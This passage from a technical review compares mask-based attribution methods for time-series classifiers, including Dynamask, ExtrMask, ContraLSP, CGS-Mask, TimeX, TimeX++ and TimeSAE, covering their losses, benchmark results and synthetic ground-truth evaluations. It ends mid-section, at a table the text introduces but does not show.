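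Dynamask's lead disappeared in a later comparison, in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023). Enguehard replaced 20 per cent of each record with patient averages and got a cross-entropy of 0.097 for Dynamask, 0.098 for integrated gradients and 0.095 for occlusion. He attributes differences from the original results to errors in Dynamask's first public code. The comparison may also have put Dynamask at a disadvantage, because Enguehard describes only the variant that preserves the output, while the original hospital experiment used the deletion variant.

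The two papers do agree that late measurements matter most. Crabbé and van der Schaar noticed that their masks concentrated on these measurements, which fits the short memory of recurrent networks. Enguehard then tested this on patients the classifier predicted would die. Masking the last 12 hours reversed all of those predictions, while masking early measurements made little difference.

### ExtrMask: learning the replacement

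Enguehard objects that a fixed blur uses only nearby values, although time series often contain patterns that repeat over long intervals. Suppose a channel spikes at regular intervals and the classifier reacts only to an unusually large spike at the end. Blurring one of the regular spikes leaves a gap in the pattern. The classifier may react to that gap, which would make an irrelevant spike look important. Another regular spike would be a better replacement.

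ExtrMask, Enguehard's method, therefore trains a neural network to produce the replacement values together with the mask. The classifier receives

X̃ = M · X + (1 − M) · N(X),

where N is a recurrent network that reads the series in both directions, and the multiplication applies to each observation separately. The loss is

loss = λ₁ · Σ|m| + λ₂ · Σ|N(X)| + error.

The first term keeps the mask small, and the last keeps the output close to the original. Without the middle term, the network could copy the input. X̃ would then equal X even with every mask value at 0, which would minimise the loss but mark no inputs as important. The middle term penalises the size of the replacement values, which pulls them towards zero unless other values help to preserve the output.

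An experiment on State with λ₁ = 1 shows the penalty's effect. When Enguehard lowered λ₂ from 1 to 0.1, AUP rose from 0.89 to 0.95, but AUR fell from 0.75 to 0.08. The network was apparently reproducing most of the important observations, so the mask no longer had to keep them.

Even with both weights at 1, the formula could leave important readings out of the mask. Keeping a reading in the mask adds a penalty of 1, while reproducing a value x through the network adds |x|. An important reading of 0.5 therefore adds a smaller penalty if the network copies it than if the mask keeps it. In standardised data, where zero is the channel's average, this puts important readings near the average at a disadvantage. The network may not be able to reproduce a single reading precisely enough for this to happen, but a larger λ₂ increases the penalty for copying.

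On State, ExtrMask scored 0.885 on AUP and 0.781 on AUR, compared with 0.711 and 0.763 for Dynamask. Three other methods had a higher AUP than ExtrMask, including LIME at 0.932. The difference between ExtrMask and Dynamask was larger on MIMIC-III. The table gives the cross-entropy after replacing the top 20 per cent of observations; higher is better.

| Method | Replaced with patient average | Replaced with zero |
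|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.127 |
| Dynamask | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| ExtrMask, replacement fixed at zero | 0.116 | 0.305 |
| ExtrMask, network reads both directions | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| ExtrMask, network reads forwards only | 0.122 | 0.344 |

The version that always uses zero as the replacement learns no replacement, yet it keeps about 76 to 94 per cent of the improvement over Dynamask, depending on the test and on which network it is compared with. Enguehard suggests that many measurements hardly vary during a patient's stay. Temporal smoothing then hides very little, because it replaces a value with the patient's own average, whereas zero, the average over the whole dataset, hides whether the patient's level is high or low. The simpler loss may also have helped, since ExtrMask has no fixed fraction to choose. The method may also have an advantage on the test in the last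 column, because both pull values to zero.

The best penalty weights differ between the two datasets. On MIMIC-III, lowering λ₁ from 1 to 0.01 raised the cross-entropy in the zero-replacement test from 0.284 to 0.534. On State, the same change lowered AUP from 0.89 to 0.51. The setting that looks best in a removal test can therefore mark many irrelevant observations as important, and these errors can't be checked directly on hospital data.

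Enguehard also tried a deletion version. Maximising the distance from the original prediction proved awkward because that distance has no natural limit, so the target was the classifier's output for an all-zero series. This version did much worse, with an AUP of 0.346 on State.

### ContraLSP: replacements from another group

*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that learned replacements can still reveal the class and that zeros or averages can produce out-of-distribution inputs. Its method, ContraLSP, pushes the replacement for each series towards the replacements for a different group of series. If a healthy patient's values replace an ill patient's, for example, the result should be realistic but contain no sign of the illness.

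ContraLSP does not use class labels to form the groups. It divides the current replacement series into two clusters by similarity. For each replacement, it computes the average distance Dₛ to its nearest neighbours in the same cluster and the average distance Dₒ to random members of the other cluster. The loss for the replacement is

max(0, Dₒ − Dₛ − 1) + Σ|replacement values|.

If Dₒ is 3 and Dₛ is 1.5, the first term is 0.5 and pulls the replacement towards the other cluster. If Dₛ is 2.5, the term is zero, although the replacement is still closer to its own cluster. The printed formula therefore pushes less strongly than its description suggests. The clusters may also reflect something other than the classes, such as age or sensor type. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that replacements made without labels may not be strong counterfactuals.

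The mask consists of noisy gates. During training, each mask value is

m = min(1, max(0, g + noise)),

where g is a learned number and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation δ. The penalty on each gate is the probability that it is open at all, which is the probability that g + noise exceeds zero. With δ = 0.5, this is 0.98 for g = 1, 0.50 for g = 0 and 0.02 for g = −1. A gate with a middling value lets through a different amount of the observation each time, which makes the output unstable, so training tends to open or close gates firmly. After training, ContraLSP drops the noise.

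A small network for each channel takes the channel's values as input and adjusts how sharply that channel's gates open. This replaces Dynamask's jump penalty and should make the mask follow trends in the data.

In the rare-time test, ContraLSP reached an AUR of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for ExtrMask and 0.67 for Dynamask. When Liu and colleagues mixed two groups of series with different important observations, the AURs were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.51, respectively. AUP was at least 0.99 for all three methods in both cases, so the AUR gaps again mainly measure contrast. On Switch-Feature, ContraLSP scored 0.98 on AUP and 0.80 on AUR, while ExtrMask scored 0.97 and 0.65.

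The contrastive loss, after which the method is named, contributed little to these results. Removing it lowered AUP only from 0.98 to 0.97 on Switch-Feature and from 0.90 to 0.88 on State, where the difference is within the margin of error. Removing the networks that smooth the gates lowered AUP more, to 0.92 on Switch-Feature and 0.77 on State.

ContraLSP's replacements were not the most realistic either. Liu and colleagues estimated how likely each kind of altered series was under the distribution of the original data. In the rare-time test, the log-likelihood was −25.2 for zeros, −23.3 for ContraLSP and −22.5 for ExtrMask (closer to zero is better). They explain that ExtrMask builds its replacements from the series itself, so these may look realistic because they retain the information they are supposed to hide. Conditional generators face the same trade-off between realism and hiding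 information.

On MIMIC-III, replacing the 20 per cent of values ranked most important with zeros gave a cross-entropy of 0.357 ± 0.044 for ContraLSP and 0.318 ± 0.051 for ExtrMask. Replacing them with patient averages gave 0.127 and 0.118. ContraLSP's lead is therefore small. Both methods also score low on some newer removal metrics.

### CGS-Mask: strips without gradients

*CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds the mask from strips, each covering several consecutive steps of one channel. Every mask value is either 0 or 1. The method searches for a mask with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the classifier's outputs. The algorithm starts with 100 random masks on a 10 × 10 grid and scores each by how much the output changes when it replaces the marked observations. Over many generations, neighbouring masks exchange strips, and the algorithm moves some strips along the series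 or replaces them with new random ones.

CGS-Mask's AUR was 0.81 in the rare-feature test and 0.82 in the rare-time test, compared with 0.58 and 0.63 for Dynamask. On MIMIC-III, replacing 10 per cent of the observations gave a cross-entropy of 0.084 for CGS-Mask and 0.072 for Dynamask. A version with strips only one step long scored 0.082, so longer strips made little difference to how well the method found influential observations.

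They do make the map easier to read. In a survey of 254 people, 66 per cent ranked the CGS-Mask map first out of six. Participants also had to find the channel with the largest total score. They took 6 seconds and were right 85 per cent of the time with a binary map, compared with 19 seconds and 41 per cent with numerical maps. Counting ones is easier than adding decimals, so this result shows that people can read the binary map quickly, but not that it describes the classifier correctly.

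### Gradients, time and repeatability

Dynamask, ExtrMask and ContraLSP need gradients of the classifier's output with respect to its input. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute these, but the requirement rules out decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, and commercial services that return only predictions. CGS-Mask, FIT and WinIT work with both.

Crabbé and van der Schaar took 3.6 seconds on average to fit a single Dynamask mask to a MIMIC-III record. At that rate, fitting one mask for each of the roughly 4,600 patients in the test set would take more than four and a half hours. Searching over fractions took 16 seconds per series in the rare-time test, 21 in the rare-feature test and 50 on State. ExtrMask and ContraLSP avoid this search, but their penalty weights need tuning for each dataset. CGS-Mask took 5.3 seconds per MIMIC-III record on a different computer,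 with 100 masks in each of 100 generations, or about 10,000 classifier runs.

Dynamask always starts from the same mask and has no random step, so repeating it on the same series and classifier should give nearly the same map. However, its published AUP on State is 0.88 in its own paper, 0.71 according to Enguehard and 0.36 according to Liu and colleagues. These differences are far larger than the reported margins of 0.02 or less. The code, classifier and settings may all have differed.

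The successors add randomness through the networks' starting weights, the noise in the gates or the genetic search. ContraLSP can be very unstable when the weights in its loss are poorly chosen. On State, raising the weight on the mask penalty from 2 to 5 lowered its average AUR over five random seeds from 0.82 to 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Liu and colleagues set that weight to 0.005 for MIMIC-III, 400 times smaller than on State. An analyst with a new dataset and no ground truth would have little to guide the choice of weight, and should at least fit the mask several times with different seeds and compare the maps.

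## Training one explainer for many series: TimeX and TimeX++

Dynamask fits a new mask to every series, whereas TimeX trains one network on a whole dataset and then uses it to produce an attribution map for any new series in a single run. Queen and colleagues timed both methods on PAM, a dataset of wearable motion sensor readings. Dynamask took 102 seconds to explain 534 test series, while TimeX took one second after 580 seconds of training. At those speeds, TimeX is faster overall, including training, after about 3,100 series. On Epilepsy, a dataset of shorter brain recordings, it is faster after about 1,600.

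TimeX also handles out-of-distribution inputs differently. It trains a copy of the classifier, called a surrogate model, to handle masked series and explains the copy, so the original classifier never runs on a masked series during training. This avoids errors from giving the original out-of-distribution inputs, but it can introduce others because the copy may rely on different observations.

### How TimeX produces a map

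Most neural classifiers have an encoder, which turns the series into a list of numbers called its embedding, and a predictor, which turns the embedding into class probabilities. The space of possible embeddings is the classifier's latent space. TimeX leaves both parts of the original classifier unchanged and processes each training series in five steps.

1. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads the series and outputs a keep-probability p(t, d) for every observation.
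2. TimeX draws a random binary mask, in which each entry is 1 with probability p(t, d) and 0 otherwise.
3. It removes the observations where the mask is 0. In a transformer classifier with one channel, it can make the network's attention mechanism ignore them. Otherwise it replaces each one with a random draw from a normal distribution that has the mean and variance of that channel at that time step.
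4. A copy of the encoder, which starts with the original's weights, turns the masked series into an embedding, and a new predictor turns the embedding into class probabilities.
5. Training adjusts the transformer, the copy and the new predictor together, so that the copy treats masked series as the original treats complete ones.

After training, the keep-probabilities are the attribution map.

The choice between 0 and 1 in step 2 has no useful gradient for training. TimeX therefore uses a *straight-through estimator*, which applies the binary value when running the network but calculates gradients as if the value varied smoothly.

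### Penalties on the mask

The first penalty is the KL divergence between each keep-probability and a fixed rate r:

p · ln(p / r) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − r)).

This compares two Bernoulli distributions, meaning two weighted coins, one of which lands on "keep" with probability p and the other with probability r.

| Keep-probability | Penalty with r = 0.5 | Penalty with r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
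| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 1.758 |

With r = 0.5, the penalty is the same for dropping an observation as for keeping it, so it makes the mask random rather than small. An observation with no effect on the rest of the loss settles at a keep-probability of 0.5, so a value of 0.5 in a TimeX map is not a sign of importance. If the copy performs worse when an observation is randomly dropped, training raises that observation's keep-probability despite the penalty.

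Queen and colleagues used r = 0.5 for every dataset except PAM, where they used 0.1. On one synthetic task, AUPRC was stable when r was above 0.4 but fell when r was low. They still suggest a lower r when the important pattern is likely to be sparse.

The second penalty is the average of |p(t + 1, d) − p(t, d)| over the series. Like Dynamask's jump penalty, it favours continuous stretches, so TimeX tends to mark most of a pattern, whereas integrated gradients often marks isolated points within it.

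### Making the copy behave like the original

*Model behaviour consistency* compares the relations between series in the two latent spaces. For every pair of series in a training batch, TimeX measures how similar their embeddings are in the original and in the copy. The loss is the average of

[sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) − sim(zᵢ′, zⱼ′)]²,

where z is the original's embedding of a complete series, z′ is the copy's embedding of the masked one, and sim is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. Suppose the original gives two abnormal heartbeats a similarity of 0.9 and the copy gives them 0.7. That pair adds 0.04 to the sum, and training moves the two closer together in the copy.

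The copy's embeddings do not have to match the original's, because rotating the copy's whole latent space would leave every similarity unchanged. Queen and colleagues want this freedom because forcing the embeddings to match could stop the copy from learning features of the explanations that the original's latent space does not represent. But the copy could also swap the positions of two classes without changing any similarity, so it needs another constraint to tie it to the original's predictions.

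*Label consistency* does this. Its definition requires the copy's prediction for a masked series to match the original's prediction for the complete series, but the printed formula is weaker. It compares the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original's predictions for two different series with the divergence between the copy's predictions for the same two. If the original predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one series and (0.1, 0.9) for the other, a copy that reverses both predictions has zero loss under this formula, even though both are wrong. *TimeX++* describes its loss as the same as TimeX's but directly compares the original's and the copy's predictions for each series, so TimeX's code may do so too.

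### Binary and continuous masks

Queen and colleagues argue that a continuous mask can preserve a prediction while ranking the observations wrongly. Suppose the label depends on which observation is largest, and the two largest are 10 and 4. A mask that multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.9 turns them into 5 and 3.6. The first is still larger, so the prediction doesn't change, but the mask scores the second higher. A binary mask avoids this because it either leaves an observation unchanged or removes it.

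The argument applies most directly to masks that shrink inputs towards a baseline and stay at values between 0 and 1. It is weaker against a finished Dynamask mask, because the area penalty has by then pushed most of the mask's values close to 0 or 1.

Experiments support binary masks, at least within TimeX. Switching to continuous masks lowered AUPRC from 0.832 to 0.670 on FreqShapes, from 0.688 to 0.569 on SeqComb-MV and from 0.472 to 0.401 on electrocardiograms, although AUP on SeqComb-MV rose from 0.833 to 0.872. The same switch in TimeX++ lowered AUPRC by 0.03 to 0.11.

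### Landmarks

Because TimeX gives every explanation an embedding, it can group series that the copy treats alike. It learns 50 *landmarks*, reference points in the copy's latent space. They start at the embeddings of randomly chosen training series and move during training so that they, too, reproduce the original's similarities. Their training does not affect the attribution maps. After training, TimeX discards any landmark that is the nearest one for only a few series. A cardiologist could look up a landmark and see several heartbeats with similar explanations, instead of reading thousands of maps.

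On electrocardiograms, the marked portions of series near the same landmark resembled one another more than those of randomly chosen series, but the groups agreed only weakly with the diagnoses. Normalised mutual information, which measures agreement between groupings and reaches 1 for a perfect match, was 0.191 for landmarks, 0.147 for k-means clustering and 0.109 for random reference points.

### Results on planted patterns and electrocardiograms

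Queen and colleagues built four synthetic tasks by inserting patterns into background noise.

- **FreqShapes** has one channel and 50 time steps. Spikes point up or down and recur every 10 or 17 steps, which gives four classes. The correct explanation is the spikes.
- **SeqComb-UV** has one channel and 200 steps. The class depends on whether the series contains two rising stretches, two falling ones, one of each or neither.
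- **SeqComb-MV** places the same stretches in randomly chosen channels out of four.
- **LowVar** has two channels. In one of them, a stretch of unusually steady values lies around −1.5 or 1.5, and the class depends on the channel and the level.

They also used electrocardiograms from the MIT-BIH database, cut into 92,511 segments of 360 steps. The classifier distinguishes normal beats from two kinds of bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. For testing, they assumed that the QRS complex is the correct explanation, based on how cardiologists diagnose these faults.

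The classifiers were transformers. The baselines included CoRTX, which trains a network to approximate Shapley values, and saliency-guided training, which changes the classifier's own training. These are the AUPRC values.

| Task | TimeX | Integrated gradients | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.832 | 0.752 | 0.698 (CoRTX) |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.712 | 0.576 | 0.573 (saliency-guided training) |
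| SeqComb-MV | 0.688 | 0.330 | 0.489 (saliency-guided training) |
| LowVar | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.498 (CoRTX) |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.472 | 0.418 | 0.374 (CoRTX) |

Integrated gradients comes closest to TimeX on most tasks and ties with it on LowVar. The level of the steady stretch may help integrated gradients on LowVar, because its scores scale with the input's distance from the baseline, which is normally zero. On electrocardiograms, integrated gradients had a slightly higher AUP than TimeX (0.595 versus 0.566) but a lower AUR (0.320 versus 0.446).

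TimeX's advantage depended on the classifier. With a convolutional network, which detects short local patterns, TimeX scored 0.784 on electrocardiograms and integrated gradients scored 0.495, but the two were practically equal on FreqShapes. With a recurrent network on SeqComb-MV, TimeX failed to converge and scored 0.130, below integrated gradients at 0.237 and WinIT at 0.352. TimeX still outputs a score for every observation when it fails to converge, so an analyst would need to check for convergence before using the scores.

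Removing either consistency term from the loss did great damage.

| Terms in the loss | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | Electrocardiograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.832 | 0.688 | 0.472 |
| Label consistency only | 0.263 | 0.079 | 0.370 |
| Behaviour consistency only | 0.232 | 0.076 | 0.162 |

A random ranking would score roughly 0.04 on SeqComb-MV, so neither term helps much there by itself. The exact form of behaviour consistency seems to matter less. Queen and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss, which pulls the copy's embedding of a series directly towards the original's. It scored 0.477 on electrocardiograms, slightly above the full method, but its AUP was lower and it did worse on the two synthetic tasks.

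### Does the copy explain the original?

Two classifiers can give the same outputs while using different inputs. Suppose a patient's heart rate and temperature always rise together. The original classifier might use only the heart rate, while its copy learns to use only the temperature. The copy could then match every prediction and every similarity, but its mask would mark a channel that the original does not use.

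Serial dependence makes a milder version of this likely within a single channel. In the earlier autoregressive example, the original classifier uses only the current value, 2.1, and outputs 0.988. If the mask drops that value and keeps the previous one, 2.0, a well-trained copy can still output about 0.90, the original's average output after a value of 2.0. Training favours keeping the current value because that matches the original more closely, but this advantage shrinks as the series gets smoother.

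Covert and colleagues proved that an ideal network trained on incomplete inputs learns to infer the missing values from the rest. Training a copy of the classifier on masked series therefore moves TimeX towards observational removal. Its maps show which observations contain enough information to reproduce the output, but the original classifier may get that information from other observations.

The synthetic tasks cannot test whether explanations of the copy generally apply to the original classifier. Only the planted pattern predicts the label in those tasks, so any accurate classifier has to use it, and a map of the copy will fit the original as well. A better test, which Queen and colleagues did not run, would be to explain two classifiers that use different but redundant channels and check whether the maps differ.

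Removal tests on the original classifier give some reassurance. *TimeX++* replaced the top-ranked 10 per cent of observations with channel averages and measured the classifier's AUC. A lower AUC suggests a better ranking.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Dynamask | TimeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM | 0.979 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Epilepsy | 0.939 | 0.816 | 0.852 |
| Boiler (simulated heating faults) | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.563 |

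TimeX did better than Dynamask on two of the three datasets, although Dynamask fits its masks directly to the original classifier. The copy's explanations therefore apply to the original to a useful degree. However, the test runs altered series through the original classifier, so part of the fall may come from the out-of-distribution inputs that TimeX tries to avoid.

### How a mask can signal the label

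*TimeX++* raises two objections to copying the classifier. Making the copy requires access to the classifier's architecture and weights, which commercial services rarely provide. A trainable copy can also learn to decode information hidden in the mask.

The network that creates the mask sees the complete series, so it can infer the label and encode it in its choice of observations. Suppose a series consists of four independent values, each −1 or +1, and the label is 1 if the fourth value is +1 and 0 otherwise. The right explanation is the fourth value, but the network could instead encode the label by keeping a −1 whenever the label is 1 and a +1 whenever it is 0.

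| Series | Label | Correct mask keeps | Signalling mask keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | the fourth value, +1 | the second value, −1 |
| −1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | the fourth value, −1 | the third value, +1 |

If the copy learns that −1 means label 1 and +1 means label 0, it agrees with the original on both series from a single observation in each, which is always the wrong one. The code fails only when all four values are equal, which happens in one out of eight series. With 20 values, it fails in about one out of 524,000.

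Running the original classifier on the masked series would reveal the trick. That classifier has learned to use the fourth value, and it cannot learn a new code because its weights are fixed. Once the mask removes that value, the classifier's output no longer follows the label.

TimeX has some protection against signalling because its copy has to reproduce the similarities between series as well as the labels, so the masks would have to encode much more information. The poor scores with label consistency alone are consistent with signalling, but the pairwise formula could also explain them. With both terms, TimeX found most of the planted spikes on FreqShapes, so signalling cannot have dominated there. *TimeX++* attributes TimeX's wider error bars in removal tests to label leakage, but its example shows only that signalling is possible, without showing that it happens in TimeX.

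### The information bottleneck

TimeX++ starts from the *information bottleneck*, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is relevant to a particular question. Applied to explanations, it selects a part X′ of the series X that minimises

I(X; X′) − α · I(X′; Y),

where Y is the label and α sets the balance. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours a compact explanation, and the second favours one that reveals the label.

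Taken literally, the principle permits signalling, because a hidden message about the label counts as information about it. It can also lead to an explanation that is far from compact. Suppose the first nine values are coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the tenth is the total of ten flips plus some noise. The label depends on whether the tenth value exceeds 5, so that value is the obvious explanation. But it is continuous, so its mutual information with the series is infinite. The nine flips contain only nine bits, so they score better on the first term.

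*TimeX++* therefore replaces the first term with two penalties, one on the size of the mask and one on its entropy. The entropy penalty is meant to push each keep-probability towards 0 or 1. An algebraic step then turns the two penalties into the same KL penalty that TimeX uses. That step has a sign error, because entropy enters the KL penalty with a minus sign, so minimizing the penalty favours uncertain keep-probabilities. With r = 0.5, an observation with a keep-probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0, while one with a keep-probability of 0 or 1 has a penalty of 0.693. TimeX++ is still a bottleneck, but it works as TimeX does, by dropping observations at random unless they are needed for the output.

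### How TimeX++ returns to the original classifier

TimeX++ creates the mask in the same way as TimeX but has no copy. A small second network, the *conditioner*, takes the mask and the series and generates a complete new series X̃. The original classifier then runs on X̃. Training minimises

JS(f(X), f(X̃)) + α · mask penalties + β · (distribution penalty + distance penalty).

The Jensen–Shannon term keeps the classifier's output for the generated series X̃ close to its output for the original. The distribution penalty is a KL divergence that makes X̃ resemble the training data. The distance penalty is the average squared difference between X̃ and a reference series, which contains the kept observations and random noise everywhere else.

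The conditioner receives the complete series, including the observations that the mask drops. The distance penalty discourages the conditioner from copying the input, as the penalty on replacement values does in ExtrMask. Removing the distance penalty makes the maps much less accurate, as the AUPRC values below show.

| Version | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | Electrocardiograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
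| Without the distribution penalty | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.642 |
| Without label consistency | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |
| Without the distance penalty | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |

Even with the penalty, some copying may remain. In a 360-step recording, restoring one dropped value that lies 2 units from its average adds only 0.011 (4/360) to the loss as printed in the paper, compared with 1.39 for making the mask certain to keep that value. The code may scale the terms differently, though, and the high scores on planted patterns suggest that the mask still mostly determines which values get through.

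*TimeX++* describes the classifier as a black box because the method does not need to copy its architecture. Training still uses gradients through the classifier, so TimeX++, like Dynamask, can only explain classifiers whose gradients are available.

### How large are the gains?

TimeX++ had a higher AUPRC than TimeX on all five tasks with a known or assumed answer. Besides the results in the table above, it scored 0.847 to TimeX's 0.712 on SeqComb-UV, and 0.947 to 0.867 on LowVar.

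The distribution penalty, which is meant to solve the out-of-distribution problem, accounts for only part of this. Removing it lowered the score by 0.061 on FreqShapes and by less than 0.02 on the other two tasks. By most measures, the generated series were more realistic than simple replacements. On FreqShapes, their estimated log-likelihood under the original data was −28.8, compared with −36.7 for zeros and −53.9 for random noise (closer to zero is better). Noise probably does worst because its values are independent of each other, so it has no serial dependence. On LowVar, the improvement over zeros was slight, from −432 to −426.

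A high score on the electrocardiogram task is weak evidence that a map describes what the classifier uses. Label consistency is the only term in the loss that involves the classifier, and removing it reduced AUPRC only from 0.660 to 0.621, still far above TimeX and integrated gradients. A mask trained without reference to the classifier can therefore find QRS complexes almost as well, perhaps because they stand out clearly from the rest of the recording. FreqShapes and SeqComb-MV are better tests in this respect, because the same change reduced their AUPRC to 0.225 and 0.095.

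Another weakness is that, for transformer classifiers, *TimeX++* apparently took its figures for TimeX and the other rivals from Queen and colleagues, whose classifiers were not identical to its own. The figures in the two papers match to four decimal places. But on FreqShapes, the newer classifier had an F1 score (an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.992, and the older one had 0.972.

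With convolutional classifiers, the two papers disagree about TimeX itself. These are its AUPRC values in each, next to those of TimeX++.

| Task, convolutional classifier | TimeX, by Queen and colleagues | TimeX, by *TimeX++* | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.994 | 0.749 | 0.913 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.782 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.784 | 0.640 | 0.673 |

In the earlier figures, TimeX beats TimeX++ on two of the three tasks. The method is evidently sensitive to settings or to the classifier, so published averages from one training setup may not hold for another.

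### From attribution to counterfactuals

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, which shares four authors with *TimeX++*, extends the method to counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a modified series that receives a different label. It answers questions such as how a recording would have to change for the classifier to call it normal. The new version learns a mask M and a table of changes E, and produces

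X + M · E.

Only observations inside the mask can change. The paper sets r to 0.1 here because a smaller mask leaves less room for adversarial noise, meaning tiny changes scattered across a series that flip its label for no recognisable reason.

On electrocardiograms, 85 per cent of the resulting series received the intended label, and on average 8 per cent of the observations changed. CoMTE, an earlier method that substitutes values from a series of another class, succeeded every time but changed every observation. The newer method made larger changes, with twice the average squared size of CoMTE's. On Epilepsy, it succeeded in 95 per cent of cases and changed 14 per cent of the observations.

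The paper presents such counterfactuals as causal confirmation of the attribution map. If changing only the marked observations changes the label, those observations influence the classifier. But the published algorithm trains the attribution and counterfactual versions separately, with different targets and different values of r. A successful counterfactual therefore supports its own mask, not the map an analyst already has. Large enough changes to observations that contributed little to the original prediction might also flip the label.

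### TimeSAE's comparison

Queen and colleagues found TimeX the best method overall, while *TimeX++* and *TimeSAE* each rank their own method first. Both later papers object that a retrained copy of the classifier requires knowledge of its structure and may not give explanations consistent with the original.

TimeSAE uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each series from a few patterns in a large learned dictionary. Training keeps the classifier's output for the rebuilt series close to its output for the real one. The patterns it uses to rebuild a series serve as the explanation. The main measure of success is faithfulness, the squared change in the classifier's output after removing the parts that an explanation marks as relevant.

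| Method | Electrocardiograms | PAM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Dynamask | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| TimeX | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| TimeX++ | 1.65 | 1.58 |
| TimeSAE | 1.78 | 2.15 |

This is a separate team's evidence that TimeX++ improves on TimeX. It is harder to judge how far TimeSAE improves on both, because the paper defines the removal step as switching off TimeSAE's own learned patterns, which the other methods do not have. Some scores also exceed 2, the largest possible squared distance between two sets of class probabilities, so the measure must use outputs other than class probabilities.

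The AUPRC figures raise further doubts. On ETTh1, a forecasting dataset of electricity-transformer readings, the paper reports 0.741 for TimeSAE, 0.719 for TimeX++ and 0.702 for TimeX. The margins of error are about 0.05, so these differences could be due to chance. TimeSAE's AUPRC on FreqShapes is also 0.741, and its faithfulness score is 2.12 on both datasets, which suggests that one table may be mislabeled. Readers also can't compare the FreqShapes figure with the 0.832 for TimeX and 0.891 for TimeX++ in their own papers, because TimeSAE's experiments used a different version of the dataset. The electrocardiogram data differ too, with 3,000 recordings of 140 steps instead of 92,511 segments of 360 steps.

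## Testing an attribution where the answer is known

To test an explainer, an analyst can plant a signal, which means adding a pattern at known positions to series that otherwise contain nothing to tell the classes apart. A good attribution map should give those positions the highest scores. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, presents a software package that builds such data by simple addition:

series = background + signal.

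The background may be noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle. The signal is zero outside a chosen window, and its pattern inside the window depends on the class. The package records the window, which serves as the ground-truth explanation.

This procedure compares the map with the signal's position, so it is a fair test only if the trained classifier uses the whole planted signal and nothing else. The usual argument, as Baer describes it, is that a highly accurate classifier probably relies on the signal if nothing else distinguishes the classes. This argument fails when the generated data contains other clues to the class, because the classifier may learn those instead.

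### Leaks and spare signal

Synthetic data can easily end up, by accident, with class information in steps that the ground truth treats as irrelevant. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, standardised their series before training. In one of their tasks, each series is 150 steps of noise, with a stretch of 60 steps raised by 1 in one class and by 2 in the other. Rescaling each series separately to a variance of 1 shrinks the noise more in the class with the higher stretch. The 90 steps outside the stretch then have a standard deviation of 0.90 in one class and 0.71 in the other. An ideal classifier could label about 94 per cent of the series correctly from that difference alone.

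Spike has a weaker leak. Its label can only change from 0 to 1, so label 1 is more common late in a series, and two of the channels drift upwards with time. On data generated by the published recipe, a classifier given only the time step would reach an AUC of about 0.67. The actual classifier's AUC of 0.99 shows that it uses the spike, but it may also use the drift.

A classifier can also ignore most of the planted signal. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) added 1 to every observation in a block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Their larger blocks cover more than 35 per cent of the 2,500 observations in a series, or over 875. If the background is independent noise with variance 1, a classifier that averages k observations from the block is right with probability Φ(√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal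 distribution. For k = 3 this is 0.958, above the 95 per cent accuracy that Ismail and colleagues required of their classifiers. A perfect attribution map of such a classifier would mark only those three observations, so its recall would be below 1 per cent. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need every informative observation.

### Checking the classifier first

Accuracy alone is thus a weak check. Because the analyst knows how the background arises, better ones are available before scoring any explainer.

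1. Take the finished series, after any rescaling, and overwrite the signal with background noise. Train a new classifier on them. If it beats chance, the data contain a leak.
2. Run the original classifier on the same altered series. Its accuracy should also fall to chance.
3. Keep each signal and draw a new background. The predictions should hardly change.
4. Exchange the signals of two classes. The predictions should follow the signals.
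5. Overwrite the signal a piece at a time. If the classifier needs only part of it, low recall is not evidence against an explainer.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's rare-feature and rare-time tests need none of this, because a known formula replaces the classifier. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) takes a third approach and derives the correct explanation from interventions on the classifier's input. Its ground truth therefore describes the classifier instead of the data. However, somebody has to choose the intervention, and an explainer that uses the same one probably has an advantage.

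### Two definitions of correctness in State

In the State dataset, a hidden state determines whether the second or the third channel sets the label. Tonekaboni and colleagues count an observation as correct only if it is in the channel that sets the label and the state changes at that step. Crabbé and van der Schaar count that channel's observations at every step, reasoning that exactly one channel determines the label at any time. Their definition makes one observation in three correct. Under Tonekaboni and colleagues' definition the share is about 2 per cent, judging by the scores of methods that rank observations almost at random.

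The example series has ten time steps, three channels and one change of state. One attribution map marks only the correct channel at the change, and another marks the active channel at every step. Each map is perfect under a different definition of the ground truth. The table gives their AUPRC, calculated without interpolating between points on the precision-recall curve.

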